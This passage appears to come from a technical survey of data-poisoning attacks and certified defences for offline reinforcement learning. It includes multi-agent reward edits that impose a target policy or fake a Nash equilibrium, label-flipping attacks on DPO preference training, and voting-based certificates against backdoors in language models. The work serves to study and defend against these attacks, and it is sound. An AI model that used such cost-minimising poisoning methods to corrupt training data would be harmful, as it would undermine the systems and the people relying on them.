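For larger problems, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves that the loss due to tampering is proportional to the amount of corruption divided by the number of records. The proof requires a known corruption level, but the experiments tune the corresponding setting. The tuned policy may well be good, but it has no certificate, because nobody has established that the tampering stays below the level the setting implies.

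### How cheaply an attacker can impose a policy

Ma and colleagues studied a learner that estimates a model from a fixed dataset and plans with it. They proved that an attacker who changes only the rewards can make such a learner adopt any policy. The attacker can do this by assigning the same small positive reward to the target action in every state and zero to all other actions. Every state then has the same value under the target policy, so only the immediate reward matters, and the target action is optimal in every state.

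They also bound the attack's total change to the rewards. Let γ be the discount factor, and let Δ be the largest amount by which an alternative beats the target action in the clean data, plus the lead the attacker wants it to have. The total change is at least (1 − γ)Δ/2 times the number of visits to the least-visited pair, and at most (1 + γ)Δ/2 times the number of records.

Ma and colleagues needed only small changes to the rewards to alter what an agent learned. They measured the size of the changes and of the original rewards as the square root of the sum of squares. Diverting an agent to a different route in two maze tasks required changes of 2.64, against original rewards of 21.61, and 0.38 against 11.09. Sending a simulated vehicle to the wrong destination required 0.73 against 112.94, spread over 400 records. However, the maze datasets contained one record per state-action pair, and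 no action could have passed the separate-bounds test on so little data. These results therefore show how vulnerable a learner is when it relies on point estimates, but give little indication of how large a change would be needed to overturn a certificate.

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to learners that maximise their long-run average reward, and to attackers who alter transitions instead of rewards. Altering rewards again always works, and the size of the change needed depends on how much worse the target policy initially performs than the policies that differ from it in one state. Altering transitions may not work. In the two-period example, an attacker who falsifies transitions could make B look better than A by making A appear to lead to L and B to G, but could not make y look better than x, because the problem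 ends after either action.

Some environments are easier to attack than others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) considers problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, so the rewards of different actions are linked. It gives a convex optimisation problem whose solution shows whether an attacker can enforce a target policy at a total cost that grows more slowly than the learning time. Solving this problem on linear approximations of more realistic environments accurately predicted which attacks succeeded. A user could run this check before deciding how closely to guard the reward records.

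### Voting among policies trained on separate data

Wider radii work because an average responds to false data in a simple, known way, which a neural network does not. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) limits how many learners any one record can affect, so there is no need to know how each learner responds.

COPA splits a dataset of trajectories, the complete records of single runs, into u parts. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part based only on that trajectory's content. An ordinary offline algorithm then trains one policy on each part, and the policies vote on the action in each state. Adding or removing a trajectory affects one part and therefore at most one vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes because the new one may be assigned to a different part.

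An attacker who controls K votes can move them all from the leading action to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2K. The leading action is therefore safe if its lead is greater than 2K. If 35 of 50 policies choose A and 15 choose B, the lead is 20 and the choice survives any nine changes. An auditor can use the same argument in reverse. If the dataset in hand is at most nine changes away from the honest one, training on the honest data would have given the same action.

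COPA has three voting rules:

- PARL counts the votes in the current state only.
- TPARL adds up the votes over the last few states, on the assumption that a good action usually remains good for several steps.
- DPARL chooses the number of recent states at each step, so as to make the average lead as large as possible.

The tolerance is exact for PARL and TPARL, meaning that one more change would alter the action for some learning algorithm. Whether DPARL's tolerance can be calculated exactly and efficiently is an open question.

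Wu, Li and colleagues tested the voting rules on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a simulated highway, with the training data split into 50 parts. Pooling votes over time raised the tolerance to tampering in Freeway, where the player mostly keeps moving in one direction. Voting on the current state alone was often better in Breakout and on the highway, where the right action changes quickly.

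COPA can also give a lower bound on the total reward. It finds every action that an attacker with K changes could cause in each state, follows all the resulting runs and reports the lowest total. This requires an environment without randomness, and the number of runs grows exponentially with their length.

Splitting the data limits how much tampering the vote can withstand. Even a unanimous vote among 50 policies tolerates only 24 changes, or 25 if the tie-breaking rule favours the leader. In the two-period example, each part would have about 23 visits per pair, and the vote could never guarantee A against more than 25 altered runs, whereas overturning the ordinary certificate takes at least 101 altered records at the start. COPA's guarantee has to allow for a single false trajectory changing a policy completely, while the widened radii use the fact that such a trajectory moves an average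 by at most 1/1,154.

### Adding noise during training

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy, a technique designed to prevent a published result from revealing any one person's data. The technique adds random noise to training so that no small group of records has much influence on the outcome. In the simplest form of the guarantee, changing up to r records can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small probability δ.

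They train 50 policies with different noise and score each action by the share of policies that choose it. The test resembles the separate-bounds test, with datasets in place of models. The lowest score the leading action could have after r changes must exceed the highest score any other action could have. Suppose the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and δ is negligible. With ε = 0.5, the leading action's score cannot fall below 0.8 × e^(−0.5) = 0.49 and the other action's cannot rise above 0.2 × e^(0.5) = 0.33, so the leading action is safe. With ε = 0.8, the bounds are 0.36 and 0.45, so the test fails.

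The method also protects the expected total reward. If J is its value on the original data and b the largest possible total, then after r changes it is at least

e^(−ε) (J − bδ)

This holds in random environments and for continuous actions, neither of which COPA can handle.

The table shows the results for DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning. The last column gives the number of trajectories that can be changed without altering the chosen action, averaged over the steps of a game.

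| Game | Training | Average score on clean data | Tolerated trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | none certified |
| Freeway | Noise 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA, 50 parts | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | none certified |
| Breakout | Noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
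| Breakout | Noise 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA, 50 parts | 325.7 | 6.6 |

In Freeway, the noisy policies tolerate several times as many changes as COPA at a similar score. In Breakout, they tolerate only 7.6 changes against COPA's 6.6 at a similar score, and further protection lowers the score sharply. With C51, another deep learner, a noise level of 2 cut the Breakout score from 389 to 103.

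Liu and colleagues also report that in Freeway their method guarantees at least half the original reward with 7.17 per cent of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. The tolerances in the table are a fairer guide than these percentages. Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, and 0.008 per cent of 976 is less than one trajectory, so the COPA figure presumably comes from a much larger dataset. COPA's reward bound also applied to a single run cut off after 400 of the usual 2,000 steps.

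### Certificates for generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies the voting method to language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Requiring every token to stay the same is often too strict because many wordings are harmless, so the paper also computes how many training examples an attacker would have to change to make the model produce one particular harmful output.

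It can take far fewer changed votes to alter the output than to make it harmful. Suppose 26 of 50 models vote for one harmless token, 24 for another and none for a harmful one. A single changed vote could produce a tie, so the output is not certifiably stable. But the harmful token has to overtake both harmless ones, and with 16 changed votes it would still trail at least one of them.

With this method, Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's calls to outside tools against changes to up to 0.5 per cent of the training data. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. The main drawback is the extra computation when the system is in use, since every model in the ensemble has to process each request.

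### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | Limit on the tampering | Guarantee | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened radii | Total change in rewards | The target action is best | Honest records are valid samples of the environment |
| COPA, actions | Number of trajectories | The voting policy's action stays the same | A finite list of actions |
| COPA, reward | Number of trajectories | Minimum reward in one run | No randomness, short runs |
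| Liu and colleagues | Number of trajectories or single transitions | Same action, or minimum expected reward | Noisy training; holds with a stated probability |
| Ghitu and Wicker | Number of training examples | Same text, or no specified harmful text | Many models vote on each output |

Only the widened radii provide evidence about whether the action is good. The other methods guarantee that tampering did not change the choice, but the choice itself may be bad. For example, 50 policies trained on confounded medical records could all choose the worse treatment. These guarantees also apply only to a system trained in the prescribed way, not to another learner using the same data. However, these methods work for neural networks, for which valid value bounds are rarely available. All of the methods require a limit on the tampering, and that limit cannot be determined from the data.

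### How fragile current learners are

Recent experiments suggest that offline learners without such protection are very sensitive to small, well-placed changes. In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) altered the training data of four common algorithms on a simulated walking task. The table gives the average returns in the most damaging of seven settings.

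| Learner | Clean data | Random noise | Targeted changes | Loss from targeted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 681 | 82% |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 522 | 83% |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 411 | 85% |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,197 | 33% |

The targeted changes fell mostly on the records that the learner's current values predicted worst. Random noise did far less harm, so the fact that a learner tolerates ordinary recording errors is poor evidence that it can resist an attacker. IQL, which never evaluates actions that are missing from the data, lost the least, but it also had by far the lowest return on clean data, and the table covers only one task.

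Thin coverage is part of the explanation. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed 1 per cent of the data by 5 per cent of its magnitude and cut performance by up to 90 per cent. They targeted sequences of decisions that rarely occur in the dataset, much as the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' proof targets the least-visited pair. If a policy takes each action in a sequence up to twice as often as the data do, a ten-step sequence can be up to 2^10 (about a thousand) times as common under the policy as in the data. Their bound on the value error grows by the same factor. This is a worst case, but it gives an auditor a reason to check the rarest parts of a dataset first.

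Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, tested cruder damage, such as reversed rewards and noisy actions, in 20 to 100 per cent of trajectories. Two offline learners, BCQ and BRAC, lost half their performance at contamination levels between 40 and 60 per cent. The paper's defence compares each trajectory with a small set of verified clean ones and gives suspicious trajectories less weight. It kept more than 80 per cent of its performance with up to 60 per cent of the data contaminated. But with the settings used, the theory shows that the weighting removes the bias from contamination only up to 50 per cent, so only the experiments support the results above that level.

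A verified sample would also help to check a certificate. With 231 verified visits to each pair, a fifth of the original number, the Hoeffding radius is 0.11. If the main dataset has not been tampered with, its average for each pair should lie within about 0.16 of the verified one. An attacker who split 762 units evenly between A and B would shift each average by 0.33 and almost certainly be caught. Splitting 162 units evenly would shift each by only 0.07 and probably go undetected.

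Models trained on human preferences face a similar threat, because an attacker may be able to reverse some of the labels that record which of two responses a person preferred. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on such labels without first estimating a reward. For a simple class of models, reversing one label shifts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, by a fixed vector of length at most 2β, where β is a training setting. To make training settle exactly on a chosen policy, the attacker has to cancel the gradient g that the clean data produce at that policy. This takes at least

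‖g‖ / (2β)

reversed labels. If g has length 10 and β is 0.1, no attack with fewer than 50 reversals can succeed, and some policies are out of reach with any number. The bound is easy to compute, but the proof covers models whose preferences are linear in fixed features, not full language models.

For language models, the available evidence comes from the voting certificates. Ghitu and Wicker used these to guarantee that preference-trained models would keep the first eight tokens of a response unchanged. They found that models trained with DPO were substantially less stable than models trained to imitate example responses.

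## Certifying a joint policy for several learners

The certificates so far assume a single learner in an environment with fixed rewards and transition probabilities. When several learners share an environment, each learner's rewards and next states also depend on the others' actions, and the others may change their behaviour as they learn.

Suppose two companies must each adopt technical standard A or B, and their products sell best if they are compatible. Each cell of the table gives the first company's estimated reward, then the second's.

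| | Second company chooses A | Second company chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First company chooses A | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| First company chooses B | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 |

The first company should choose A if the second chooses A more than 40 per cent of the time, and B if the second chooses A less often. An analyst who left the second company's choices out of the records could easily certify the wrong action. If the second company chose A in 80 per cent of the records, A would average 0.68 for the first company and B 0.28, so with enough data A would pass the single-learner test. If the second company later chose A only 20 per cent of the time, A would be worth 0.32 to the first company and B 0.52.

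The analyst must therefore record joint actions, which list one action for each learner, and estimate each learner's reward separately. With several states and periods, the resulting model is a Markov game. The example has four joint actions with two rewards each, so it needs eight intervals, as in the two-period example. With a total error allowance of 5 per cent, 1,154 visits to each joint action again give each interval a radius of 0.05.

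### Dominant strategies and Nash equilibria

A dominant strategy is an action that is best for a learner whatever the others do. Neither company has one. A joint action meets the weaker condition of being a Nash equilibrium if no learner can gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. The example has two equilibria in which neither company randomises, one where both choose A and one where both choose B.

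The strict versions of both definitions require each learner's action to be better than its alternatives, not just as good. The state-by-state versions apply the definitions to the action values in every state and period, assuming that all learners follow the target joint policy afterwards. Game theorists call such an equilibrium Markov perfect. It must hold even in states that the learners would never reach by following the target policy.

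With a radius of 0.05, both companies choosing A is a strict Nash equilibrium in every plausible game, because if the other company chooses A, then A is worth at least 0.75 and B at most 0.25. But both choosing B is also a strict equilibrium in all of them, since B is then worth at least 0.55 and A at most 0.25. Certifying one equilibrium is therefore not enough to predict what the companies will do. The target must also either consist of dominant strategies or be the only equilibrium.

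### The test for dominant strategies

In their 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues use dominant strategies. Let πᵢ(s) be learner i's target action in state s, and let a₋ᵢ stand for the actions of all the other learners. The target joint policy passes if, in every state and period,

Qᵢ⁻(s, πᵢ(s), a₋ᵢ) ≥ Qᵢ⁺(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ι

for every learner i, every alternative action aᵢ and every combination a₋ᵢ. This is the separate-bounds test, repeated for everything the others might do. The bounds come from the same two recursions as before. The amount ι is a small positive number that the analyst chooses, and Wu and colleagues interpret it as the smallest difference the learners can detect.

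The companies fail this test. If the other company chooses B, then A is worth at least 0.15 and B at most 0.65, so the margin is −0.50.

A target that passes is the only dominant-strategy equilibrium in every plausible game. To find it, a learner only has to avoid dominated actions, which are those that some other action beats whatever the other learners do. In a one-period game, it does not have to predict the others' choices or know their rewards. The learners do not have to agree on which plausible game they are in.

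Games with several periods also require assumptions about what the learners expect of each other, because the action values assume that everyone follows the target policy later. In the last period, each learner follows it out of self-interest. In the period before, each learner must also expect the others to avoid dominated actions in the last period, and earlier periods require longer chains of such expectations. A learner that expects the others to make mistakes later could reasonably depart from the target policy.

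The prediction also covers many learners that never build a model. Wu and colleagues consider algorithms that add a bonus to each value estimate or subtract a penalty from it, and then compute an equilibrium in each state. They prove that these learners' values are those of an equilibrium in some plausible game if the bonus or penalty is no larger than the reward radius plus the largest change in expected next value that the transition radius allows. Such bonuses are usually proportional to the horizon H, so the analyst may need reward radii H times as wide, which multiplies the required visits by about H².

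### Why every joint action needs data

Suppose that rewards lie between −b and b, and that some joint action never occurs in the last period's records for some state. Its reward could then be anywhere in that range. If the joint action includes learner i's target action, that action could be worth only −b, and if it includes an alternative, the alternative could be worth b, so the test fails in either case. Wu and colleagues therefore assume full coverage, which means that every joint action occurs at least once in every state and period.

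This assumption is demanding because n learners, each with A actions, have A^n joint actions in each state and require n(A − 1)A^(n−1) comparisons. With five learners and four actions each, that is 1,024 joint actions and 3,840 comparisons per state. Learners that have settled into a routine produce records of only a few joint actions, so the analyst may have to make them experiment, which may have serious downsides.

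Full coverage is also an obstacle for an attacker. An attacker who tries to impose a policy by changing all the recorded actions to the target actions would leave the alternatives without any data, and a learner that is optimistic about untried actions might then choose them.

### Altering rewards at the least cost

An attacker who can edit rewards wants to make the target pass with the smallest total change. Wu and colleagues show that finding this change is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently.

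Most of the problem is already linear. Each estimated reward is an average of the recorded rewards, so it changes in proportion to any edit. The edits do not affect the visit counts or the recorded next states, so Hoeffding radii and the sets of plausible transitions stay fixed. An empirical Bernstein radius would not work because it depends on the variance of the rewards.

Two parts of the attacker's problem need rewriting. The first is the total cost, which is a sum of absolute changes. The attacker can replace each absolute value with a new variable that must be at least as large as the change in either direction. The second part, the worst plausible transition, is harder to rewrite. When the rewards are known, it can be found by sorting the next states by value, but here the edits could change the order.

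Wu and colleagues use linear programming duality instead. Every linear minimisation problem has a matching maximisation problem, its dual. Any permitted solution of the dual gives a number no larger than the minimum, and the best one gives the minimum itself. The attacker can therefore add the dual's variables to the main problem. Any permitted values for them give a valid lower bound, so a target that passes with that bound also passes with the true minimum. The upper values work the same way.

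The programme is efficient relative to the size of the data, but the number of comparisons grows exponentially with the number of learners, n.

### When an attacker can make any policy pass

Even unlimited editing may not be enough, because the edited rewards must stay between −b and b and the radii remain. Wu and colleagues prove that an attacker can make any target joint policy pass if every reward radius ρ satisfies

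ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ

The proof uses the most extreme edit. Each learner's reward becomes b whenever it took its own target action and −b whenever it did not, regardless of what the others did. With a common radius ρ, the target action in period h has a lower value of

(H − h + 1)(b − ρ)

because the learner receives at least b − ρ in that period and in each of the H − h periods after it. An alternative gives at most −b + ρ immediately. Afterwards everyone follows the target policy, for which the estimated reward is b, and clipping keeps the highest plausible reward at b too. The alternative's upper value is therefore

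−b + ρ + (H − h)b

Subtracting this from the lower value of the target gives a margin of 2b − (H − h + 2)ρ, which is smallest in the first period, where it equals 2b − (H + 1)ρ. Without clipping, each of the H − 1 later periods would add another ρ to the upper value, reducing the first-period margin to 2b − 2Hρ. The published linear programme for several periods omits the clipping to simplify the notation, so it may find no solution even when the condition guarantees that one exists.

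As in Ma and colleagues' attack on a single learner, every state has the same value under the target policy. The transition probabilities therefore do not appear in the condition, and the attack works even if the learners know nothing about them.

To turn the condition into a number of visits, Wu and colleagues use the radius

ρ = 2b √( ln(HSA^n/δ) / N )

where S is the number of states, N the number of visits to each joint action in each state and period, and δ the total error allowance. The condition then holds if

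N ≥ 4b²(H + 1)² ln(HSA^n/δ) / (2b − ι)²

For example, suppose there are two learners with two actions each, 20 states, ten periods and an error allowance of 5 per cent. The ratio inside the logarithm is 10 × 20 × 4/0.05 = 16,000. With b = 1 and ι = 0.1, the radius must be at most 1.9/11 = 0.173, which takes about 1,298 visits to each combination of state and joint action in each period. There are 80 such combinations, and each episode visits one per period, so the dataset needs at least 103,840 episodes. Without clipping, the radius would have to be at most 0.095, which would take 4,291 visits. The formula gives a wider radius than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality with a separate interval for each learner's reward would reduce the 1,298 visits to about 742.

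These figures apply when someone can set the rewards freely. Unmanipulated data would usually need far more visits, because the true differences between actions are rarely as large as 2b.

### What it costs to impose a joint policy

For a single period, Wu and colleagues measure the cost with dominance gaps. A dominance gap is the amount by which a learner's target action falls short of passing against one combination of the others' actions. It equals

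largest (estimate + radius) among the alternatives − target's estimate + target's radius + ι

or zero if this is negative. In the example of the two companies, let ι be 0.05 and let the target be for both to choose A. Each company's gap is zero if the other chooses A. If the other chooses B, the gap is 0.65 − 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.55. With 1,154 visits to each joint action, the attacker has to change the recorded rewards by 2 × 0.55 × 1,154, or about 1,269 units.

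In general, the cost for one period is at least the sum of the gaps times the smallest number of visits, and at most the same sum times the largest. The sum may include an extra term, which Wu and colleagues describe as minor, for gaps that the attacker cannot close without exceeding the reward limits.

With several periods, the total cost is at least the cost for the last period alone. If every joint action could plausibly lead to all states with equal probability, the cost is at least the sum of the costs for all the periods. In that case, the attacker cannot rely on the target action leading to better states, so the immediate rewards have to favour it in every period. Uncertainty about transitions therefore makes the attack more expensive. The cost is at most the sum of the one-period costs plus

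2bnHSN + H²ρSnA^nN

where N is now the largest number of visits to any joint action and ρ the largest radius. The first term is enough to change every learner's reward for the target joint action by the full range of 2b, and the second allows for the radii that build up over the periods.

No attack has to cost more than 2bHSnA^nN, the price of changing every reward by the full range. If the target already passes, the cost is zero. At the other extreme, Wu and colleagues construct datasets in which the target always yields −b and the alternatives always yield b. Any successful attack on them costs at least

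NHSnA^(n−1)(2b + 2ρ + ι)

with N visits to each joint action. The factor nA^(n−1) counts the combinations of others' actions that each learner could face. With two actions per learner, it is 4 for two learners, 80 for five and 5,120 for ten.

This exponential growth in the lower bound offers less protection than it seems to, because full coverage requires a dataset that also grows exponentially, with NHSnA^n recorded rewards. Dividing the lower bound by that number gives an average change of (2b + 2ρ + ι)/A per recorded reward, regardless of the number of learners. An attacker who can edit a fixed share of each record is therefore no worse off when there are more learners.

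### Settling for a unique Nash equilibrium

Many pairs of learners compute Nash equilibria, so we can predict their choices if the target is the only equilibrium. *On Faking a Nash Equilibrium* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), later retitled *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, develops this weaker requirement for two learners in a zero-sum game. Whatever one learner gains the other loses, so both rewards can be described by a single number R, which the first learner wants to be high and the second wants to be low.

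Suppose neither learner randomises in the target (π₁, π₂). In a single-period game, it is the unique equilibrium exactly when

R(a₁, π₂) < R(π₁, π₂) < R(π₁, a₂)

for all alternatives a₁ and a₂. The first learner would lose by changing its action alone, and so would the second. Some formulas in the paper have these inequalities reversed, but the attack that Wu and colleagues construct uses the direction given here.

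These conditions guarantee uniqueness because the equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable. If there were a second equilibrium, the first learner's strategy from it, paired with the second learner's target action, would also be an equilibrium. The first learner would then have two equally good strategies against π₂, which the strict inequality rules out. The two companies' game can have two strict equilibria because it is not zero-sum.

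Wu and colleagues call the games that satisfy the conditions the unique Nash set. An attack succeeds if and only if every game the learners might infer from the edited data lies in this set. With several periods, the conditions apply to the action values in every state. In terms of the bounds, the target passes if

Q⁻(π₁, π₂) ≥ Q⁺(a₁, π₂) + ι

Q⁺(π₁, π₂) ≤ Q⁻(π₁, a₂) − ι

The second line is the separate-bounds test for the second learner, whose values are the negatives of the first learner's. Minimising the cost of the edits is again a linear programme. The result also covers learners that compute coarse correlated equilibria, a looser kind of equilibrium in which a shared random signal can coordinate the players. In a zero-sum game, a policy is the unique equilibrium of one type exactly when it is the unique equilibrium of the other.

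Each comparison now changes only one learner's action, so we need data only for joint actions in which at least one learner follows the target. In a table of rewards, these are the target's row and column. With ten actions per learner, that is 19 of the 100 joint actions. Requiring less data also means a weaker prediction, because if the second learner departs from the target, the first learner's target action may no longer be its best response, whereas a dominant strategy would remain best.

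### How accurate the estimates must be

For this version, Wu and colleagues prove that an attacker can make any target without randomisation pass if every reward radius in the target's row and column satisfies

ρ ≤ (b − ι) / 4H

The published condition on ρ is sufficient but not necessary. The attacker sets R to 0 for the target, −b if only the first learner departs from it, and b if only the second does. In the first period, the target is worth at least −Hρ, while a departure by the first learner is worth at most −b + Hρ. The margin is therefore at least b − 2Hρ for the first learner and, by symmetry, for the second. This attack works when ρ ≤ (b − ι)/(2H), which is twice the published limit.

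With b = 1, ι = 0.1 and H = 10, the published condition requires a radius of 0.0225, and the direct calculation requires 0.045. Under the radius formula above, these radii correspond to about 76,500 and 19,100 visits to each required joint action. Both are much larger than the 1,298 visits for dominant strategies, even though a unique equilibrium is the weaker requirement.

This is because the conditions apply to different games. In the first paper, the attacker can give both learners the maximum reward for following the target. In a zero-sum game, raising one learner's reward lowers the other's, so the attacker can create a difference of at most b for both at once, instead of 2b. Clipping does not help either, because the target's reward of 0 is in the middle of the permitted range.

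### Two small experiments

The first experiment uses rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The target is for both players to choose rock. The dataset contains one record for each of the five joint actions in which at least one player chooses rock. In two of these, a player beats rock with paper. To make rock the best reply to rock, the attacker only has to turn each of these wins into a loss of ι = 0.01. Each win changes by 1.01, for a total change of 2.02. The general-purpose attack behind the feasibility condition would require a total change of 4, because it turns both wins into full losses. The dominant-strategy attack is impossible because four of the nine joint actions have no data.

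This calculation sets the radius to zero, so it applies to learners that treat their point estimates as exact. With a radius of 0.05 and the same number of visits to each joint action, each of the two changes would need to be 0.10 larger, and the cost would be 2.22 per visit.

The second experiment uses matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. The recorded rewards are random, averaging 0.5 when the coins match and −0.5 when they differ. The target is for both players to show heads. The table gives the average cost of three attacks for datasets of three sizes.

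| Attack | 1 record | 10 records | 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest unique-Nash attack | 1.06 | 9.09 | 99.47 |
| General-purpose attack | 2.12 | 16.08 | 250.46 |
| Dominant-strategy attack | 2.06 | 18.31 | 198.38 |

The column headings appear to refer to the number of records per joint action, since the costs then match the average rewards. To make heads the second player's best reply to heads, the attacker has to close a difference of 1 between two averages, at a cost of about 1 per record.

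The dominant-strategy attack changes the rewards by about twice as much as the unique-Nash attack, but this probably overstates how much extra change dominance requires. The first paper's attack edits the two players' rewards separately, and each player has one gap of 1. If every record contained a single number for both players, raising the reward for heads against tails from −0.5 to just above 0.5 would close both gaps at once. Heads would then be dominant for both players with a change of about 1 per record. For this game, the weaker coverage requirement seems to be the more important advantage of the unique-Nash approach.

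### Why a mixed equilibrium cannot pass

Unedited matching pennies has only a mixed equilibrium, in which each player shows heads half the time. Neither test can certify a mixed equilibrium, because a player is willing to randomise only between actions of equal value, and so none of those actions can have a positive margin over the others.

The exact probabilities are also sensitive to small errors. With average rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 and a radius of 0.05, the equilibrium probability of heads ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 across the plausible games. Wu and colleagues conclude that installing a unique mixed equilibrium is generally impossible when the learners' uncertainty covers a region of games rather than a single game. An analyst could still report the range of probabilities, which here shows that both actions are used in every plausible game.

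The problem disappears if the players know the rewards exactly. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, study a designer who gives the players the payoff table. In a zero-sum game, the designer can make a mixed target the unique equilibrium if and only if, in every state, both players randomise over the same number of actions. The designer can also choose the value of the game, within the limits on rewards.

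The algorithm first solves a problem with linear constraints, which makes the target an equilibrium but not necessarily the only one. It then adds a small random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game whose only equilibrium is the target. With probability one, the sum has no other equilibrium. On a laptop, the method handled games with 512 actions per player in about ten seconds.

### Designing rewards for a desired outcome

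A benevolent designer can use the same calculations. Wu and colleagues use a simplified version of Morra in which both players show one or two fingers. In equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1/12 per round. Changing three of the four payoffs by at most 0.14 each makes the game fair without altering the equilibrium strategies.

Another example simplifies the best strategy for players of a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors. The original equilibrium uses three actions with probability 1/9 each and two with probability 1/3 each. Changing two payoffs by 2 each makes all five actions equally likely.

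Wu and colleagues distinguish the one-time cost of changing the payoff table from the continuing cost of the changed payoffs that players receive. If the target involves no randomisation and the redesign changes only the payoffs of the alternatives, the designer pays nothing once the players have settled on the target.

The two-company example shows how this could work with estimated rewards. Suppose that a regulator wants both companies to adopt standard A and promises 0.55 to any company that adopts it alone. Adopting A alone is then worth an estimated 0.75, or at least 0.70 at a radius of 0.05, while each company gets at most 0.65 if both adopt B. Standard A becomes a dominant strategy for both companies in every plausible game, with a margin of at least 0.05. Both therefore adopt it, so the regulator pays nothing.

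A promise to only one company would also make A the unique equilibrium. If A is dominant for the first company, the second does best to choose A too, with a margin of 0.50. For someone editing the dataset, this would halve the amount of editing needed, from 1,269 to about 635 units. But the second company would have to work out what the first will do, so the prediction would no longer cover every learner that avoids dominated actions.

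That dependence on what others are expected to do creates a different weakness. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a player who misleads an opponent about the player's own rewards without changing the opponent's. In its example, the victim chooses up or down and the attacker chooses left or right. The victim earns 1 from up and right or from down and left, the attacker earns 5 from up and left, and all other rewards are zero. A victim who knows the attacker's rewards expects left and chooses down, so the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker convinces the victim that the attacker prefers right, the victim chooses up, and the attacker chooses left and earns 5.

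The trick works because the victim's best action depends on the attacker's action. In a one-period game, a learner whose target action passes the dominant-strategy test would choose that action whatever it believed about the other player's rewards. In a longer game, false beliefs could still mislead the learner, because its action values depend on what the other player does later.
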